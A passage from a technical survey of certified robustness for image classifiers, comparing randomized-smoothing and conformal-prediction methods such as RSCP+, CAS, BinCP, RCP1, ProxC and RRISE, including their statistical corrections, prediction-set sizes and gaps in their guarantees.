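Confidence sequences save far fewer samples when the goal is an accurate estimate of $p_A$. Voráček ran both of his until the interval was narrower than a set width. Reaching a width of 0.02 took nearly 50,000 samples on average, and reaching 0.01 took nearly 200,000, twice the usual number. This stopping rule guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the true $p_A$ exceeds the reported lower bound by at most the set width, whereas Chen and colleagues aim for a target without guaranteeing it.

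Bounding the error in the probability does not bound the error in the radius. When all votes agree, the upper end of the interval for $p_A$ is 1 regardless of the number of samples. The radius is infinite at that point, so no number of samples can limit the loss compared with the true radius. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the loss against the radius from a finite maximum sample size.

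## Corrections for prediction sets that must hold under attack

A certified radius protects a single predicted label. If a model instead returns a prediction set of several labels, an attacker succeeds by pushing the true label out of the set. Smoothing can prevent this too, but the set depends on hundreds of labelled examples as well as the new input, and sampling error affects all of them.

### How conformal prediction works

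Conformal prediction turns the output of any classifier into prediction sets. It needs a calibration set of N labelled examples that the model did not see in training, and a score s(x, y) that measures how well label y fits input x. The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to y. One computes the true label's score for each calibration example and chooses a threshold t so that about a fraction 1 − γ of these scores are at least t. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at least t.

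With N = 200 and a miscoverage level γ of 0.1, t is the 20th lowest calibration score. If t is 0.2 and a new photograph scores 0.62 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", the set contains "cat" and "dog".

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The score of the new input's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores. It falls below t only if it is one of the 20 lowest, which happens with probability 20/201, just under 0.1. For other values of N and γ, t is the calibration score with rank γ(N + 1), rounded down, and the set coverage is

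$$\Pr[\text{the set contains the true label}] \ge 1-\gamma.$$

This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the prediction sets are larger. The coverage is an average over inputs, so it can be higher for easy images than for hard ones. It is also an average over calibration sets, so a particular calibration set can give coverage below the guaranteed level. The distribution that Zargarbashi and colleagues give implies that coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets when N = 200 and γ = 0.1.

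### Lowering the threshold to allow for an attack

An attacker who perturbs the new input breaks exchangeability, because the calibration inputs are still clean. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski attacked ordinary conformal sets on CIFAR-10, very small perturbations reduced coverage almost to zero.

Smoothing limits the damage. Take a score between 0 and 1 and replace it by its average over Gaussian noise, $\bar s(x,y)=\mathbb{E}[s(x+\varepsilon,y)]$. If the true label's smoothed score is at least t at the clean input, the certificate function from Section 1 shows that it is at least

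$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(t)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

at every point within a distance r. Using this number as the threshold therefore keeps the true label in the set after any such perturbation, provided that the ordinary set would have contained it before. With t = 0.4, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the threshold drops to 0.23. A lower threshold also admits more wrong labels, so robust sets are larger.

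Asaf Gendler and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as Randomized Smoothed Conformal Prediction, or RSCP.

### Exact averages and sampled ones

The RSCP guarantee assumes exact smoothed scores, but RSCP estimated them with uncorrected sample averages. Yan and colleagues judged its certificate invalid because of this flaw, which Section 2 describes.

The obvious correction is to put a confidence bound on every calibration score, since the threshold depends on all of them. Yan and colleagues considered this difficult. If 10,000 independent bounds each hold with probability 0.999, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.00005. But lowering each bound's failure probability to one in ten million keeps the probability that any of them fails to at most 0.001, and it makes a Hoeffding margin only 53% wider. Two later methods, CAS and BinCP, use this approach.

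Yan and colleagues avoid it by leaving the calibration scores uncorrected. Conformal prediction does not require a score to estimate anything accurately, so a sampled average $\hat s$ can serve as a score even though it is random. If every input goes through the same procedure, with the same number of fresh noise samples, the N + 1 sampled scores are exchangeable and the rank argument still applies. Coverage on clean data therefore holds with any number of noise samples, even one, which is the starting point of the method RCP1 in Section 7. Coverage may fail if calibration uses 10,000 samples per input but new inputs get only 100, because the scores no longer have the same distribution.

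The rank argument does not extend to a perturbed input. The guarantee there relies on the certificate function, which relates the exact average scores at the clean and perturbed inputs, not their sampled estimates. If the sampled score is too high at the clean input and too low at the perturbed one, the true label could miss the lowered threshold even though both exact averages obey the certificate. The correction is therefore needed where the certificate is applied to sampled scores.

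### The RSCP+ repair

The corrected method, RSCP+, relates the two sampled scores to each other through the exact scores. Let x be the clean input, x̃ the perturbed input, y the true label, and b the Hoeffding margin from Section 4 for failure probability β.

1. The sampled score $\hat s(x,y)$ is at least t, by the conformal guarantee.
2. The exact score $\bar s(x,y)$ is then at least t − b, except with probability β.
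3. The exact score $\bar s(\tilde x,y)$ is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(t-b)-r/\sigma)$, by the certificate function.
4. The sampled score $\hat s(\tilde x,y)$ is lower than this by at most b, except with probability β.

RSCP+ therefore includes every label y for which

$$\hat s(\tilde x,y)\;\ge\;\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(t-b)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)-b.$$

By the union bound, steps 2 and 4 together add at most 2β to the probability of missing the true label. Choosing t for a coverage of 1 − γ + 2β offsets this, so the final coverage is at least 1 − γ. With β = 0.001, γ = 0.1 and 200 calibration points, t becomes the 19th lowest score instead of the 20th. Yan and colleagues use scores that measure disagreement between input and label, so their inequalities are reversed.

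The defender never sees the clean input, so the sampled score in step 1 exists only in the proof. For the same reason, step 2 needs Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin does not depend on the variance of the scores. Step 4 concerns the input the defender receives, so the empirical Bernstein bound can replace Hoeffding's there.

The two bounds are enough for any number of calibration points or labels, because the calibration scores need no bounds and coverage depends only on the true label.

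### Why RSCP+ returned every label

The two margins can lower the threshold more than the allowance for the attack does. Yan and colleagues used 256 noise samples and β = 0.001, which gives b = 0.116. In the earlier example, the allowance for the attack lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.23. The margins then lower it to 0.026, so the set includes any label with an average score above that. With 10,000 samples, the threshold would be 0.19.

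With the usual scores, a target coverage of 90% and a radius of half σ, RSCP+ put every label into every prediction set on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Without the correction, the CIFAR-10 sets averaged 2.1 labels, up from 1.5 before the allowance for attack.

Scores are never negative, so a threshold of zero or less admits every label. At these settings, this happens whenever t is below 0.36. To avoid it, the model would have to give the true label an average probability above 0.36 on about nine in ten calibration images. The ImageNet model could hardly do so, since its smoothed version classified only 57% of images correctly at this noise level. With 10,000 samples, t would only have to exceed 0.075.

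Yan and colleagues made the prediction sets smaller in two ways. Their post-training transformation, applied before smoothing, replaces each score with its rank among the scores of 500 held-out examples, then passes the rank through a steep S-shaped curve. The curve is centred at the rank that about a tenth of the true labels fall below. A rank one percentage point above the centre becomes 0.98, and one percentage point below becomes 0.02. Few true labels then have a score near the threshold, so lowering the threshold admits fewer additional labels. Before smoothing, the density of true-label scores at the centre is 4T, where T is the curve's width parameter, so T should be small. The experiments use T = 1/400, although Yan and colleagues call for a large T in one line of their appendix.

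The other method, robust conformal training, retrains the classifier. It simulates calibration and the lowered threshold within each training batch and penalises large sets. The average numbers of labels, using the model's probability as the underlying score, were:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ with the usual score | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| With the transformed score | 2.3 | 26.1 | 1,000 |
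| With the transformed score and retraining | 2.3 | 18.3 | not reported |
| With the transformed score and a Bernstein bound | not reported | not reported | 59.1 |

Adding the held-out examples to the unmodified method's calibration set still left every label in its prediction sets, so those examples did not give the modified method an unfair advantage. Retraining helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, where it made the sets slightly larger with another common score.

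The choice of bound makes a large difference in the ImageNet column. Most of the 1,000 labels score close to zero on every noisy copy. For these labels, the margin is 0.070 with empirical Bernstein and 0.116 with Hoeffding. The threshold, before the margin in step 4 was applied, evidently lay between these two values, so the Hoeffding version admitted every label while the Bernstein version could reject most of them.

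More samples also make the prediction sets smaller. With the transformed score on CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 samples reduced the average set size from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

### CAS and the distribution of scores

In 2024, Zargarbashi and colleagues designed CAS (CDF-aware sets), which accounts for the attack during calibration. For each calibration point, CAS computes a lower bound on the true label's smoothed score over the perturbation ball, and it sets the threshold from these bounds. It then compares a new input's smoothed scores directly with the threshold. The guarantee holds because the true label's score after the attack cannot be below the lower bound for the clean input, and that bound is exchangeable with those of the calibration points.

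The lower bound comes from the layered certificate in Section 4. For each calibration point, CAS estimates the distribution of the true label's noisy scores and corrects it with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For a new input, it estimates only each label's average score and adds an empirical Bernstein margin.

One can also use the layered certificate to compute an upper bound on the clean score of each label of the new input. This takes longer because each input needs a certificate for every label. On CIFAR-10, with 204 calibration points and 100 test images, computing the bounds during calibration instead reduced the total time from 3.1 seconds to 0.9 seconds.

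It also gave smaller sets after correction. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality uses the same error margin at every threshold, so the corrected bound has to allow for an unlikely label sometimes scoring high, even when all its sampled scores are near zero. When CAS applies the inequality to new inputs, this allowance can be enough to let such labels into the set. During calibration, CAS applies it only to true labels.

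In tests on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per input, RSCP's corrected sets grew to include almost all ten labels at large radii, while CAS's stayed small. For ImageNet, the paper reports only uncorrected sets.

CAS can also protect against an attacker who alters the calibration images instead of the new input. If this attacker can move every calibration image by up to 0.12, the correction raises the average set size from 2.47 labels to 3.17. At 0.25, it raises the average from 4.48 to 7.32. If the attacker can alter only three images, the correction makes almost no difference.

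### BinCP and votes

In 2025, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski replaced the average score by a vote. Their method is called BinCP, for binarized conformal prediction. A noisy copy of the input votes for label y if the score of y on that copy is at least a vote threshold τ. The probability of a vote,

$$p(x,y)=\Pr[s(x+\varepsilon,y)\ge\tau],$$

then serves as the conformal score. Calibration gives a threshold p* for it, and the robust set contains every label whose vote probability at the received input is at least $c^{\downarrow}(p^{*})$, where c↓ is the lower certificate function.

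CAS needs a certificate for each calibration point, but BinCP needs only one. The certificate function is increasing, so applying it to all the calibration probabilities would not change their order. BinCP can therefore find p* first and apply the function only to p*.

Each noisy copy either votes for a label or doesn't, so BinCP can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. It computes a lower bound for each calibration point and an upper bound for each label of the new input. In one of the paper's simulations, a Clopper–Pearson bound from 100 votes had a smaller error than an empirical Bernstein bound from 250 scores. BinCP needs no correction for the kinds of noise, described in Section 8, that allow exact probabilities.

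Votes depend only on whether a score passes τ. On a hard ImageNet image, the true label may have an average probability of only 0.01, and the margin of an averaging method can be much larger than that. If τ is 0.005, the same label may still get most of the votes. The steep curve in the RSCP+ transformation has nearly the same effect, since it turns almost every score into a value close to 0 or 1. Voting also works with unbounded scores, such as a network's raw outputs.

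Voting discards information that the layered certificate uses, namely how far a score lies above or below τ. The loss seems small, because on ImageNet the two methods gave sets of similar size when neither used a correction.

### A budget for 200 calibration points and 1,000 labels

Both methods raise the calibration target to 1 − γ + α and divide the failure probability α among their bounds. CAS gives half of α to the calibration points and half to the labels, while BinCP gives every bound the same share. The table shows the shares for α = 0.001, with the approximate width of a margin in standard deviations:

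| Method | Each calibration point | Each label | Margin, calibration point | Margin, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.0005/200 = 0.0000025 | 0.0005/1,000 = 0.0000005 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| BinCP | 0.001/1,200 = 0.00000083 | 0.00000083 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The margins assume a normal approximation, so for CAS they only indicate how strict the bounds are. In BinCP, the 1,000 labels use five sixths of the budget, whereas ten labels would use about a twentieth.

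CAS does not need to divide its error probability among the labels to guarantee coverage. Only a wrong bound on the true label can cause a miss, because errors in the other bounds affect only whether those other labels are included. RSCP+ omits the division for the same reason. The true label is unknown, but it does not depend on the noise drawn for the new input, so each label's bound could use the full 0.0005 that CAS reserves for all the labels together. This would reduce the margin from 4.9 standard deviations to 3.3.

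The calibration points don't need to share the budget either, because BinCP could use the RSCP+ argument. It would leave the calibration counts uncorrected and use them to choose a minimum count of k votes out of n. Let L be the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for k votes with failure probability α/2. If the true label's vote probability at the clean input is below L, a fresh count reaches k with probability below α/2. The chance that the true label has a vote probability below L and still reaches k votes at the clean input is therefore below α/2. Using L in the certificate function, and a second bound with failure probability α/2 at the received input, gives coverage of at least 1 − γ. The margin is then 3.3 standard deviations for any N and any number of labels. A margin of 4.8 standard deviations needs about twice as many noise samples for the same precision.

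### Whether the vote threshold must come first

A Clopper–Pearson bound on the number of votes requires a vote threshold τ that does not depend on the noise samples being counted. The threshold can be fixed in advance or computed from separate data. If τ is adjusted until the calibration samples give the desired result, the counts from those same samples are no longer binomial. The formal proof for BinCP does not address this problem, which Section 3 also described for a candidate class chosen using the same votes that certify it.

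In the image experiments, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski fixed the share of votes at 0.6 and took τ from the samples. For each calibration point i, BinCP finds the level τᵢ that 60% of the true label's sampled scores reach. It then chooses τ from the τᵢ in the usual conformal way, so that about a fraction 1 − γ of them are at least as high. It replaces 0.6 with the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for a 60% share of n votes instead of counting the votes again.

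This is valid even though τ comes from the samples. If τᵢ is the k-th highest of n sampled scores, the true probability of reaching it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, at least for continuous scores. The Clopper–Pearson bound in Section 3 comes from this same distribution, so the true probability is below the bound only as often as the budget allows. By the union bound, this guarantee holds for all calibration points at once. The lower bound is the same number for each point, so the guarantee still holds when τ is chosen from the τᵢ. For a new input, BinCP draws fresh noise after fixing τ, so the ordinary bound applies.

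Choosing τ therefore requires separate samples if BinCP bounds new counts made with the chosen τ, but not if it bounds the fixed share of votes.

### What the corrections did to set sizes

On CIFAR-10, BinCP gave small sets with about 150 noise samples per input, whereas the corrected sets of CAS grew considerably when it used fewer than 2,000. The difference comes from the bounds. With 200 calibration points, ten labels and α = 0.001, a 60% share of 150 votes has a lower bound of 0.42, which falls to 0.24 for a radius of σ/2. A label with no votes has an upper bound of 0.08, so BinCP can exclude it. With 150 samples, CAS must subtract 0.21 from every share in its calibration distributions and add 0.17 to the average of a label whose score is always zero.

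Without correction, the prediction sets of CAS were only slightly larger with about ten samples per input, so noise in the estimates does not explain their growth.

With 2,000 samples and σ = 0.25, these were the average numbers of labels on CIFAR-10:

| Radius | CAS, 90% coverage | BinCP, 90% | CAS, 95% | BinCP, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.75 | 3.30 |
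| 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 9.95 | 4.56 |

The two methods' sets become more similar as the number of samples grows. Coverage on clean images exceeds the target because the sets allow for an attack that has not happened. At radius 0.50 and a target of 90%, BinCP covered 98.9% of true labels and CAS covered 99.9%.

In a separate comparison, BinCP also gave smaller sets than RSCP+ did with its transformed score. Yan and colleagues had set aside 5,250 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for calibration and the ranking step. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski considered so many labelled examples unrealistic and gave RSCP+ about 380 instead. Using the transformed score within BinCP made its sets slightly smaller at larger radii.

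On ImageNet, the corrected version of CAS put all 1,000 labels into its sets at 90% coverage, even with 2,000 samples. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore compared set sizes across sampling budgets at 85% coverage. BinCP gave smaller sets, and the correction did not make them much larger.

The union bound over 1,000 labels, the suggested cause of CAS's large prediction sets, is probably only part of the reason. At 2,000 samples, the Bernstein margin for a label whose score is always zero is 0.018, so CAS includes every label unless its threshold exceeds 0.018. With a union bound over only ten labels, the margin would still be 0.012. The low scores of true labels on the hardest tenth of ImageNet images seem to matter more, and using votes avoids that problem.

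BinCP can't exclude any label beyond a certain radius, a limit similar to the ceiling on the certified radius in Section 3. With another common score and σ = 0.25, both methods returned all ten CIFAR-10 labels at radius 0.75, which is 3σ. For BinCP, this follows from the sample size. With α = 0.001, a 60% share of 2,000 votes has a lower bound of about 0.55, which a shift of 3σ reduces to 0.002. A label with no votes has a higher upper bound, 0.006, so it is included however good the model is. With these settings, the limit is about 2.6σ. Fixing the share of votes at 90% instead of 60% would raise it to about 3.6σ.

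## Certifying with one noise draw or a learned predictor

The corrections described so far estimate a probability for every new input, which takes from 100 to 100,000 model runs. Several newer methods avoid these repeated runs. They either use a single noise draw and limit their errors on average, or predict the probability without sampling the model.

These methods change the kind of guarantee as well as the amount of computation. For every input, CERTIFY issues a false certificate with probability at most α over the noise. A marginal guarantee limits only the average failure rate over inputs from the same distribution as a calibration set, so the failures can all fall on the same few inputs.

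| Method | Model runs for a new input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | about 100,000 | per input |
| RCP1 | 1 | on average over inputs and noise |
| Proxy certificates | 51 | on average over inputs and noise |
| Accelerated Smoothing | about 100 | none for the radius |
| RRISE | 1 | on average over clean inputs |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 1, plus derivatives | only for an approximation of the smoothed classifier |

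### One noisy copy per input

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, built their method RCP1 on a fact from Section 6, that a conformal score may be random as long as every input gets the same treatment. RCP1 works as follows:

1. Add one noise draw to each calibration input and compute the true label's score on the noisy copy.
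2. Choose the threshold in the usual conformal way, but for a stricter coverage level 1 − γ′.
3. Add one fresh noise draw to the received input and return every label whose score on that copy reaches the threshold.

To see why this resists attack, we fix the calibration data and their noise, which fixes the threshold. For a new clean input with true label y, let b be the probability, over the input's noise alone, that the set contains y. The set either contains y or doesn't, so the lower certificate function c↓ from Section 1 applies, and the probability is at least c↓(b) for any perturbed version of the input.

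The value of b for a particular input is unknown, and RCP1 does not estimate it. But the conformal guarantee ensures that b averages at least 1 − γ′ over inputs and calibration sets. The remaining question is whether this also bounds the average of c↓(b).

It does, because c↓ is convex. Its slope at b is $\exp(sz-s^2/2)$, with $s=r/\sigma$ and $z=\Phi^{-1}(b)$, and this increases with b. For a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

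$$\mathbb{E}[c^{\downarrow}(b)]\;\ge\;c^{\downarrow}(\mathbb{E}[b])\;\ge\;c^{\downarrow}(1-\gamma').$$

Suppose b is 1 for half of the inputs and 0.8 for the other half, and r is half of σ. The worst-case probabilities are 1 and 0.634, which average 0.817. Applying c↓ to the average b of 0.9 gives 0.783, which is lower and therefore safe. If c↓ were concave, the inequality would reverse and the argument would fail. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that c↓ is convex for other noise distributions too.

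To guarantee coverage of 1 − γ under attack, RCP1 sets c↓(1 − γ′) equal to 1 − γ and solves for the stricter level:

$$1-\gamma'=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

For 90% robust coverage, with 200 calibration points, this gives:

| r/σ | Calibrate for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93.7% | 12th lowest score |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 7th lowest |
| 1 | 98.9% | 2nd lowest |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | none, so every label is included |

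The method estimates nothing about the new input, so it has no failure probability α and no confidence bound. But it has a maximum radius, which depends on the number of calibration points. At 90% coverage, the maximum is 1.30σ with 200 points and 1.81σ with 1,000. This explains a jump in the CIFAR-10 results, which used about 205 calibration points. With σ = 0.5, the average set had 5.3 labels at a radius of σ and all ten at 1.5σ, which is above the maximum.

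### Set sizes and run times against BinCP

BinCP, the voting method from Section 6, is the natural comparison. These are average numbers of labels on CIFAR-10 for σ = 0.25 and 90% coverage. The BinCP figures follow from the differences that Zargarbashi and colleagues report:

| Method | Radius 0.12 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP1, 1 sample | 2.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| BinCP, 50 samples | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
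| BinCP, 100 samples | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10 |
| BinCP, 200 samples | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

RCP1 does about as well as BinCP with 100 samples at the smallest of these radii but falls behind as the radius grows. On ImageNet, its sets were similar in size to those of BinCP with 64 to 128 samples. With a ResNet and σ = 0.5, they averaged 14 labels at radius 0.06, 34 at 0.25 and 98 at 0.5.

Reducing the number of samples reduces the running time almost proportionally. For a large vision transformer behind a denoiser, processing 1,000 ImageNet images on one H100 graphics card takes an estimated 71 minutes with 128 samples per image and 33 seconds with one. A user can use the time saved to run a better model. In the ImageNet comparison, RCP1 with the transformer took less time than BinCP with a much smaller ResNet and returned smaller sets.

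### What averaging over the noise gives up

BinCP's coverage is also an average over inputs. But if BinCP would cover the true label at the clean input, it also covers that label at the perturbed input, apart from a small chance of sampling error. RCP1 guarantees coverage of perturbed inputs only on average over the noise. At a radius of σ, an attack can lower an input's probability of coverage from 0.9999 to 0.997, or from 0.6 to 0.23, and both drops are compatible with 90% coverage overall.

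The sets also vary more between runs. Two runs of RCP1 on the same image can give considerably different sets, although this does not reduce the average coverage. The variation matters if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the set includes the true label with probability 0.99, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will miss it. The guarantee also requires that the attacker choose the perturbation without knowing the noise (see Section 10).

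The same argument can limit errors other than a missing label. Conformal risk control is a version of conformal prediction that keeps an average loss below a chosen level. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied it to street scenes, where a mask marks pedestrians and may miss at most 15% of their pixels on average. Extending this guarantee to perturbations up to 0.06 enlarged the average mask from 18.9% to 25.2% of the image.

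### Proxy certificates

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues used risk control to replace the robustness certificate. Their method, ProxC, accepts a prediction if the base classifier's confidence in the predicted label, measured on one noisy copy of the input, exceeds a threshold λ. Confidence on one copy proves nothing about that input, so the guarantee must come from the choice of λ.

Calibration uses 200 to 500 clean inputs, which need no labels. For each one, ProxC runs the ordinary smoothing certificate at the chosen radius, with 2,000 noise samples, and records whether it succeeds. It also draws one more noisy copy and records the confidence. Let ρ be the tolerated rate of false approvals, 5% in the experiments, and let K(λ) be the number of calibration inputs that have no certificate but would be approved at threshold λ. ProxC takes the lowest λ for which

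$$\frac{1+K(\lambda)}{N+1}\;\le\;\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\rho)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

An attack can change the smoothed classifier's answer only if the clean input has no certificate, so it is enough to limit approvals for inputs without one. An attack can raise the probability that ProxC approves an input, but the upper certificate function bounds the increase. This function is concave, so Jensen's inequality again extends the bound from individual inputs to the average. The defender doesn't need to know the clean version of a new input, because it appears only in the proof.

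The right-hand side shrinks quickly. With ρ = 5% and σ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at radius 0.14 and 0.41% at radius 0.5. At radius 0.75 it is 0.08%, which is less than 1/501, so even 500 calibration points force ProxC to reject everything. These are the results on ImageNet with a ResNet, as percentages of all images:

| Radius | Full certificate | Certified and correct | ProxC approves | Approved and correct | False approvals |
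|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 53.6 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 54.7 | 47.6 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 0.3 |

Deciding whether to approve an input takes one model run instead of 1,950. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the whole process takes 51 runs instead of 2,000. ProxC can also be used as a filter, so that the full certificate runs only on the inputs ProxC rejects. At radius 0.14, this approved 72.4% of images with 829 runs on average, 2.3 percentage points more than the full certificate approves alone. The extra images are the false approvals, so filtering does not restore the per-input guarantee.

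Two other versions make different trade-offs between calibration effort and performance. ProxC-H uses up to 20,000 noise samples per calibration input. It avoids the loss from Jensen's inequality by applying the certificate function to each input separately. It chooses λ with one batch of noise and checks it with Clopper–Pearson bounds on a fresh batch, for the same reason that CERTIFY uses two batches. With the vision transformer at radius 0.5, ProxC-H approved 49.8% of images, compared with 37.5% for ProxC, and it could approve 38.9% at radius 0.75. ProxC-A needs no certificate, even for calibration. It takes both the label and the confidence from a single noisy copy, and it limits how often it approves a label that differs from the model's clean prediction.

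### What a 5% average error allows

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. At radius 0.14, ProxC approves 56% of images, so the guarantee would allow about 9% of the approvals to be false. The measured figure was about 4%, counting as false every approval without a full certificate, including those that no attack could exploit.

On 10,000 images, CERTIFY at α = 0.001 is expected to issue at most 10 false certificates, and a second run with new noise would again give each image at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. ProxC at ρ = 5% may falsely approve 500 images, and these may be largely the same on every run, such as most of the images of a rare class. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the risk can exceed the limit within a class or for inputs unlike the calibration data. The risk is also averaged over calibration sets, and the measured rate in one test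 with the vision transformer was 5.8%. They suggest using ProxC where such errors are tolerable, as in auditing large data sets.

ProxC's proof seems to have a gap because the certificate covers the exact smoothed classifier's label, while ProxC returns the label chosen by a vote over 50 noisy copies. The two labels can differ when an attack has pushed the top class's probability close to one half. CERTIFY abstains after such a mistake because it checks the label on a second batch. ProxC has no second batch, so it can detect the mistake only through the confidence from one copy.

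### Predicted votes that nobody cast

A learned predictor can also estimate the top-class probability directly. In 2024, *Accelerated Smoothing* trained a second network, called a surrogate, to predict from the clean image what share of the noisy votes each class would get. Generating the training data, with 100,000 noise samples for every CIFAR-10 training image, took 180 to 190 hours.

For a new image, the method first runs PREDICT with 100 noise samples to find the top class. If the surrogate predicts the same class, the method multiplies the surrogate's predicted share by 100,000 and enters the result in the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a vote count. The reported certification time is 18 to 25 milliseconds, compared with 11.5 seconds for sampling.

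The resulting radius is not a certificate. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the randomness of 100,000 independent votes, but these votes were never drawn, and the bound does not account for the surrogate's error. If the surrogate predicts 0.95 where the true probability is 0.90, the bound subtracts only about 0.002, so the reported radius is 1.62σ instead of 1.28σ. Entering a billion imaginary votes would reduce the amount subtracted without adding information. The 100 real votes support the choice of class, but the method does not use them to bound its probability.

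The surrogate's radius exceeded the sampled one on about a fifth of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. The sampled radius is a lower bound, but with 100,000 samples it is typically only about 1% below the exact radius at these radii, which can't explain an excess this large. With σ = 0.5, the smallest surrogate certified 43.1% of images correctly at radius 0.5, compared with 42.7% for the sampling it imitates. The higher accuracy is a sign of overestimated radii, not a better method. The paper concedes that the surrogate's estimates need a stronger mathematical basis.

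### RRISE and its calibrated surrogate

RRISE, published in June 2026, adds the missing correction. Park and colleagues copy the base classifier and retrain the last part of the copy on vote shares from 10,000 noise samples per training image. The retrained copy, called the surrogate, returns a class and a probability q for a clean image in a single run.

Calibration finds one number d to subtract from every q. For each held-out input, RRISE samples the base classifier under noise and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of the surrogate's class. The difference between q and this bound shows how far the surrogate may have overestimated. RRISE sets d so that a chosen share of the differences, about 75% in the main experiments, are no larger. The radius for a new input is

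$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-d).$$

The proof assumes that the new input is sampled in the same way as the calibration inputs. Its difference is then equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so q − d is a lower bound on $p_A$ except with the chosen failure probability. If q − d is above one half, the surrogate's class must also be the smoothed classifier's answer.

The certified accuracy, counting any positive radius, was close to that of sampling:

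| Data set | RRISE | 10,000 samples | 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.4% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 34.8% | 34.8% |

These results allow a total failure probability of 0.25, which is 250 times the usual 0.001. Park and colleagues give the sampling methods the same 0.25, but there it limits each input's chance of a false certificate on each run. With RRISE, up to a quarter of all inputs may have radii that are too large, and running it again does not change those radii. Because this limit covers all inputs, including those that get no positive radius, the guarantee would allow half of the certificates to be false if only half of the inputs got one. Stricter settings increase d and shorten the radii.

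Such a lenient setting also reduces the number of samples needed. At a failure probability of 0.25, three unanimous votes are enough to establish a majority. In the table, 500 samples did as well as 10,000 on this measure, so RRISE's saving over an equally accurate sampler is about 500-fold rather than 10,000-fold.

RRISE also has to sample the training images, so it saves computation only after enough queries. Compared with drawing 10,000 samples per query, it uses less total computation after about 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, which are the numbers of training images in those datasets. Compared with methods that adapt the sample size, the paper reports that this takes about 200,000 queries on CIFAR-10, but its own formula and average sample counts give 70,000 to 85,000.

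More seriously, the guarantee covers only clean inputs. An attacker who alters an image before RRISE sees it breaks the exchangeability with the calibration inputs. The surrogate is also an ordinary network that runs without noise, so nothing prevents a small perturbation from changing its class or raising q. The certificate shows that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball, but RRISE does not run the smoothed classifier. ProxC avoids this problem because its confidence comes from a noisy copy, so the certificate function limits how much an attacker can change it. RRISE seems better suited to measuring a model's robustness on clean data than to defending the model.

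### Laplace-bridged smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, replaces the noisy runs with an approximate calculation. The calculation needs a clean image, a trained network and an estimate of the uncertainty in the network's last layer. The network doesn't need to be trained with noise.

The calculation treats the network's internal features as a linear function of the input near x, so Gaussian noise in the input gives approximately Gaussian raw scores for the classes. The mean of these scores comes from one ordinary run of the network, and their covariance comes from the derivatives of the features and the uncertainty in the last layer. A set of formulas called the Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion ignores correlations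 between the scores of different classes.

The method draws random lists of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often class A has the largest entry. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson bound for this count in the usual radius formula. These draws take far less computation than running the network. The paper reports nearly ten times less computation per image than sampling on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speed-ups of up to 494-fold on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. It also reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing.

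The paper describes its bound as statistically valid. The bound accounts for the randomness of the Dirichlet draws, but not for the difference between the approximate probability they estimate and the true $p_A$. More draws bring the estimate closer to the approximate probability, which may be above or below $p_A$.

The difference could be large, because a linear approximation is justified only for small disturbances and smoothing noise is not small. With σ = 0.25, a typical noise draw has a length of about 14 on CIFAR-10 and 97 on a 224-by-224 colour image, while the certified radii are mostly below 1. Networks trained without noise often change their answers under noise this large, and the paper shows that ordinary smoothing certifies few of their predictions.

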